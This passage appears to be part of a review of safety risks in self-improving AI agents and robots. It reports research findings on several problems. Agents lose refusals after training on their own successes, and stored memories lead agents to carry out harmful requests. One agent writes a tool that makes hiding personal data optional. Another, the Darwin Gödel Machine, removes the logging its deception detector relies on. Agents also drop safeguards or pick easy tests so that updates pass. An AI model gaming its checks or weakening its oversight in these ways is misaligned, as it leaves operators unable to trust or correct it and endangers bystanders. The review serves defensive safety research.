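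The discovery was also less independent than it sounds, because the message that opens each night already includes a count of the replies that reached the limit and an instruction to fix the counted failures. It is still impressive that the agent connected the count with the instruction and found a place in the network where an edit would help. But the text-only household has no camera images or arm movements, so the equivalent in the kitchen would be an orchestrator that edits itself and leaves the policy that moves the gripper unchanged.

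The edit had a side effect that matters more for safety. The agent tended to hit the limit when it second-guessed itself, and after the edit, the share of replies without the words "Wait", "However" or "Actually" rose from 42% to 48%. Having fewer second thoughts helps with a task like putting a clean knife in a drawer, but it might also make the agent less likely to refuse a dangerous request, and the paper reports no test of this.

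### Safety lost through changes to the weights

Safety can decline even if nobody attacks the agent or wants it to behave badly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term "misevolution" for when an agent improves itself in a way that leads to unintended and sometimes harmful results. They looked for it in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

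One test of weight updates used Absolute-Zero, in which a language model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Over 200 training steps, the model received a standard set of harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Additional safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

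Some of these models began as base models, which usually have little training in refusing requests, so SEAgent is a clearer example of lost refusals. SEAgent operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. After training itself, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

Self-direction may not have caused the decline. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. Shao and colleagues didn't train an otherwise identical model on tasks chosen by people, so the problem may come from any training that rewards finishing tasks and never rewards refusing them. However, self-training does remove the person who would normally choose the data and could add examples of refusal.

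### Safety lost through memory

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model whose weights never changed. It worked through a set of programming tasks three times and saved summaries of strategies that had helped. With these summaries in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the summaries as references and make its own decision raised refusals to only 66.9%.

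Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and stored the episode. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers had jumped. Shao and colleagues measured this with only ten test questions, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but the refund appears in the logs before the jump.

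*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these memory studies to a household robot. Seven language models planned tasks in a simulated home, and the system stored lessons only from harmless tasks. The agents then received a separate set of harmful household instructions, with up to three relevant memories in the prompt. All seven models carried out more of the harmful instructions than before, by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. GPT-4o, for example, went from 21.2% to 29.0%.

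Longer prompts can make a model less reliable whatever they contain. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful household instructions each agent carried out, in percent, in a version of the experiment where the memory kept growing during use:

| Model | No memories | Padded prompt, no memories | With memories |
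|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 16.0 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 22.7 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 26.8 | 36.8 |

The padded prompts had little effect, so the content of the memories seems to be responsible. Those memories describe how to complete tasks. A lesson such as "find the object, pick it up, put it in the appliance" is harmless when the agent is putting a potato in a microwave, but the agent could follow the same steps with a metal fork, which would be dangerous.

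Part of the increase reflects greater skill rather than less caution. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In 18 to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the memory, the agent might have attempted the harmful task but produced a plan that wouldn't run. Counting completed harmful tasks can therefore overstate the safety of an agent that often fails to produce working plans.

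Storing memories of refusals reduced the harm, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests more often. A kitchen robot arm with too many such memories might refuse to move any knife, even to put it in the dishwasher.

### More capable and less safe

SEABench, a benchmark by Das and colleagues, measures both effects of self-improvement at once. Its agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. They can revise their written instructions, memory procedures or tools, but never their weights. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences has practice tasks followed by safety tests. The practice tasks reward useful habits such as completeness and speed, and the safety tests check whether the agent applies those habits where they don't belong. For example, an assistant that has learned to gather every relevant record for a doctor's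 appointment might do the same when an employer asks a question.

Across 720 tests with three language models, agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for otherwise identical agents that hadn't. The agents that had changed themselves also had 316 safety failures, while the unchanged agents had none.

The zero for the unchanged agent is partly a result of how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They kept tasks that the unchanged agent handled safely, then reworded each up to five times, looking for versions that made the changed agent fail. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Counting every version tried during the search gives a fairer comparison. The changed agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24%), which is still a clear difference. Even these rates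 are probably higher than in everyday use, because the search was designed to find failures.

In the 720-test set, agents failed most often when they revised their tools (56% of cases), compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that made hiding personal details optional instead of the default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 55% of the harm in tool cases, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the tool's code.

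Changes to weights and changes to memory probably call for different monitoring. Shao and colleagues saw safety decline gradually when the weights changed, which is another reason to compare each new version with the original release. A single episode stored in memory was enough to cause bad behaviour, so a monthly check could miss weeks of it.

### How much of this applies to robots

Most of this evidence concerns language agents. Shao and colleagues changed the weights of models that write code, make plans or operate computers. Zhao and colleagues' household agents had fixed weights and planned in a simulation, and SEABench tests office and personal assistants. Fan and colleagues' agent changed its own weights between tasks, but in a text-based household simulation and without safety tests. None of these experiments let a physical robot retrain itself in service and then measured whether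 it had become more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark designed for humanoids that change themselves, so there is no standard way to run such an experiment yet.

The closest evidence from robots comes from ordinary fine-tuning by researchers. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement but differ in whether the result is dangerous, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. They trained several VLAs only on the safe tasks and then gave them the dangerous instructions. As training progressed, success on the safe and dangerous tasks rose together.

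They repeated the test with π0 on a real Franka arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby, with 100 attempts per instruction:

| Training | Safe tasks completed | Dangerous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe demonstrations plus refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The refusal examples showed the arm approaching the object and then returning to a resting position. When the training data included as many of these as ordinary demonstrations, the real arm almost never completed a dangerous task, and its success on safe tasks did not fall. In simulation, the method worked less well when the safe and dangerous versions of a task looked alike. An outside vision-language model that could stop the robot recognized every electrical and fire hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables.

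Early in training, these robots completed few dangerous tasks because they completed few tasks of any kind, so they didn't necessarily lose any caution as they improved. This differs from SEAgent's lost refusals, but a person standing next to the robot is no safer. If the kitchen arm retrains itself on its own successes and staff only ask it for harmless things, those successes will contain no refusals, and practice at putting mugs on trays may also make it better at putting them on a hot hob.

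Counting only completed dangerous tasks understates the risk. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a robot reached the point just before the harm, even if it then dropped the object. In simulation, π0 trained only on safe tasks completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached that point in 61% of attempts. Some of the apparent safety came from poor execution, which further training would correct.

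### What a body adds

The most obvious difference is that a robot's mistakes can injure people, as *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper also describes how errors can spread from an agent's perception to its plans and actions, and it lists self-changing agents that weaken their own safety among the possible causes. A personal assistant that sends the wrong file does damage, but an operator can restore the assistant and sometimes recall the file. If the kitchen arm spills boiling water on someone, restoring the old weights doesn't help that person.

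Shao and colleagues identify four routes to misevolution. Nguyen and colleagues add a fifth, an outdated description of the robot's own body, because the robot's other checks depend on that description.

Suppose a joint in the kitchen arm has worn down, so that the gripper is three centimetres lower than the software calculates. The agent trains itself to carry mugs along a faster route and tests the route in a simulator. The simulated gripper clears the rim of a glass by two centimetres, but the real one would hit it. Testing the route on a hundred reserved tasks in the same simulator would miss the collision too. The error can make a bad update look like an improvement, because a route that passes closer to the glass is shorter.

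Comparing the old and new versions under identical conditions doesn't solve this either, since both tests use the same wrong measurements. The check has to come from outside the robot's own description. Before every update, the operator could have the arm touch a fixed mark on the counter, and test nothing until the measured position agrees with the calculated one. This would take under a minute for the kitchen arm. A humanoid would need more checks, because its feet, hands and balance can drift separately.

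Copying updates across a fleet adds a different problem. Arms that learn separately will tend to make different mistakes, so an operator can check one against another. Suppose instead that a hundred arms share one memory, and an employee in a hurry praises one of them for handing over a knife before the employee's hand is clear. The arm stores the episode as a success, and by the next morning all hundred arms have the same bad lesson. The operator then has no healthy arm to compare them with.

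A reasonable precaution is to let an arm use its own new memories under supervision and require review before those memories are shared with other arms. But sharing also means one correction can repair the whole fleet, if someone notices the problem and the arms still accept corrections.

### When the agent approves its own changes

In the experiments that let agents change themselves freely, the agent often has some influence over the evidence for the change. Nguyen and colleagues note that a robot that chooses its own tasks can avoid those it is likely to fail, which would make its test results look better than they should. This can happen without any intent. If a kitchen arm trains and tests on the requests that are easiest for it to repeat, the difficult ones will disappear from both the training data and the tests.

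A related risk is that the agent changes the tools used to check it. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves its own code, removed the logging that its detector for false statements needed, so the detector could no longer find any.

Fan and colleagues designed their system to guard against some of these dangers. The surrounding software sets aside 300 practice tasks and refuses any request to use them early. It runs the original and edited versions on the same tasks, reports the uncertainty, and labels small differences as noise. On the fourth night, this led the agent to drop an edit that had looked good on the agent's own tests. Reserved tasks are therefore a good answer to the objection that the agent writes tests it can pass.

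The agent still makes the final decision about whether to keep an edit, using the weights it had when the night began. If an earlier edit made it less careful, it will judge the next one less carefully. Its instructions allow it to keep an edit if the targeted fault clearly decreases and task completion doesn't clearly fall. In the one successful confirmation, the measured change in completion had a standard error of 2.1 points, so the test would miss a true loss of four points about half the time. The tests measure only completed tasks and wasted steps, so they wouldn't reveal that the agent had stopped refusing dangerous requests.

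An outside examiner, either a person or a separate program, can remove the conflict of interest by choosing the tests, keeping them private and deciding whether to keep the change. But an examiner that measures only success can still approve updates that violate safety constraints, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns. The survey recommends checking safety when a change enters the agent and again when the agent uses it.

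So and colleagues found a less obvious weakness in such tests. They studied language agents that edit the prompts and rules around a fixed model, and gave them several overlapping safeguards against the same harm. They define the margin of a set of safeguards T as

m(T) = the smallest number of safeguards whose removal from T leads to harm

where "harm" means that the agent misbehaves in more than 5% of risky tasks. Suppose a blocking rule and a written note each stop the kitchen arm from putting things on the hob. Someone would have to remove both before the arm did anything dangerous, so the margin is 2. If an update deletes the note, the rule still blocks every attempt. A safety test finds no change, but the margin has fallen to 1, and the next fault could cause a fire.

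In the main experiment, each agent handled several people's login details, and each round proposed deleting one of its safeguards against using the wrong person's account. Five of six agents lost their protection under an acceptance test that kept any version with a higher score. Requiring a statistically significant improvement protected all six, because most deletions had seemed to help only by chance.

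That protection failed when the safeguards slowed the agent down. In a simulated computer-maintenance job with a tight limit on steps, removing every safeguard raised success on harmless tasks from 30% to 100%. The same statistical test then let seven of twelve agents lose their protection, because deleting a check improved their scores. Larger tests made this worse. At one level of slowdown, all six agents kept their protection when the test had 20 tasks, and all six lost it when the test had 40. Larger tests are normally better for judging an update, but they are also more likely to detect the small gain from removing a safeguard.

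The deletions in these experiments were proposed deliberately, so the results don't show how often an agent would delete its own safeguards. When So and colleagues let a language model rewrite the instructions freely, it seldom deleted a safeguard outright and more often loosened the checks inside it. The experiments also involved prompts and rules rather than weights, but something similar could happen during retraining if a policy forgets how to refuse while a blocking rule hides the problem.

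Two remedies worked in tests by So and colleagues. They made the safety text read-only, and they switched off each safeguard in turn to check that the rest still prevented harm. The second remedy matters whenever the operator later replaces a component. For example, with one set of instructions that had lost some of its safeguards, the agent misused login details in 2.5% of risky tasks when it ran on the original model, but in 57.5% when it ran on a weaker one.

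For the kitchen arm, this suggests letting the agent propose changes without giving it access to the reserved tests, the logs or the safety stop. The operator would choose the tests and include pairs like Chen and colleagues', such as putting a mug on the tray and putting a mug on a hob that is switched off. The arm should complete the first task and refuse the second, both with the blocking rule on and with it off. If it reaches for the hob when the rule is off, the operator should reject the update, even if the arm now puts more mugs on the tray.
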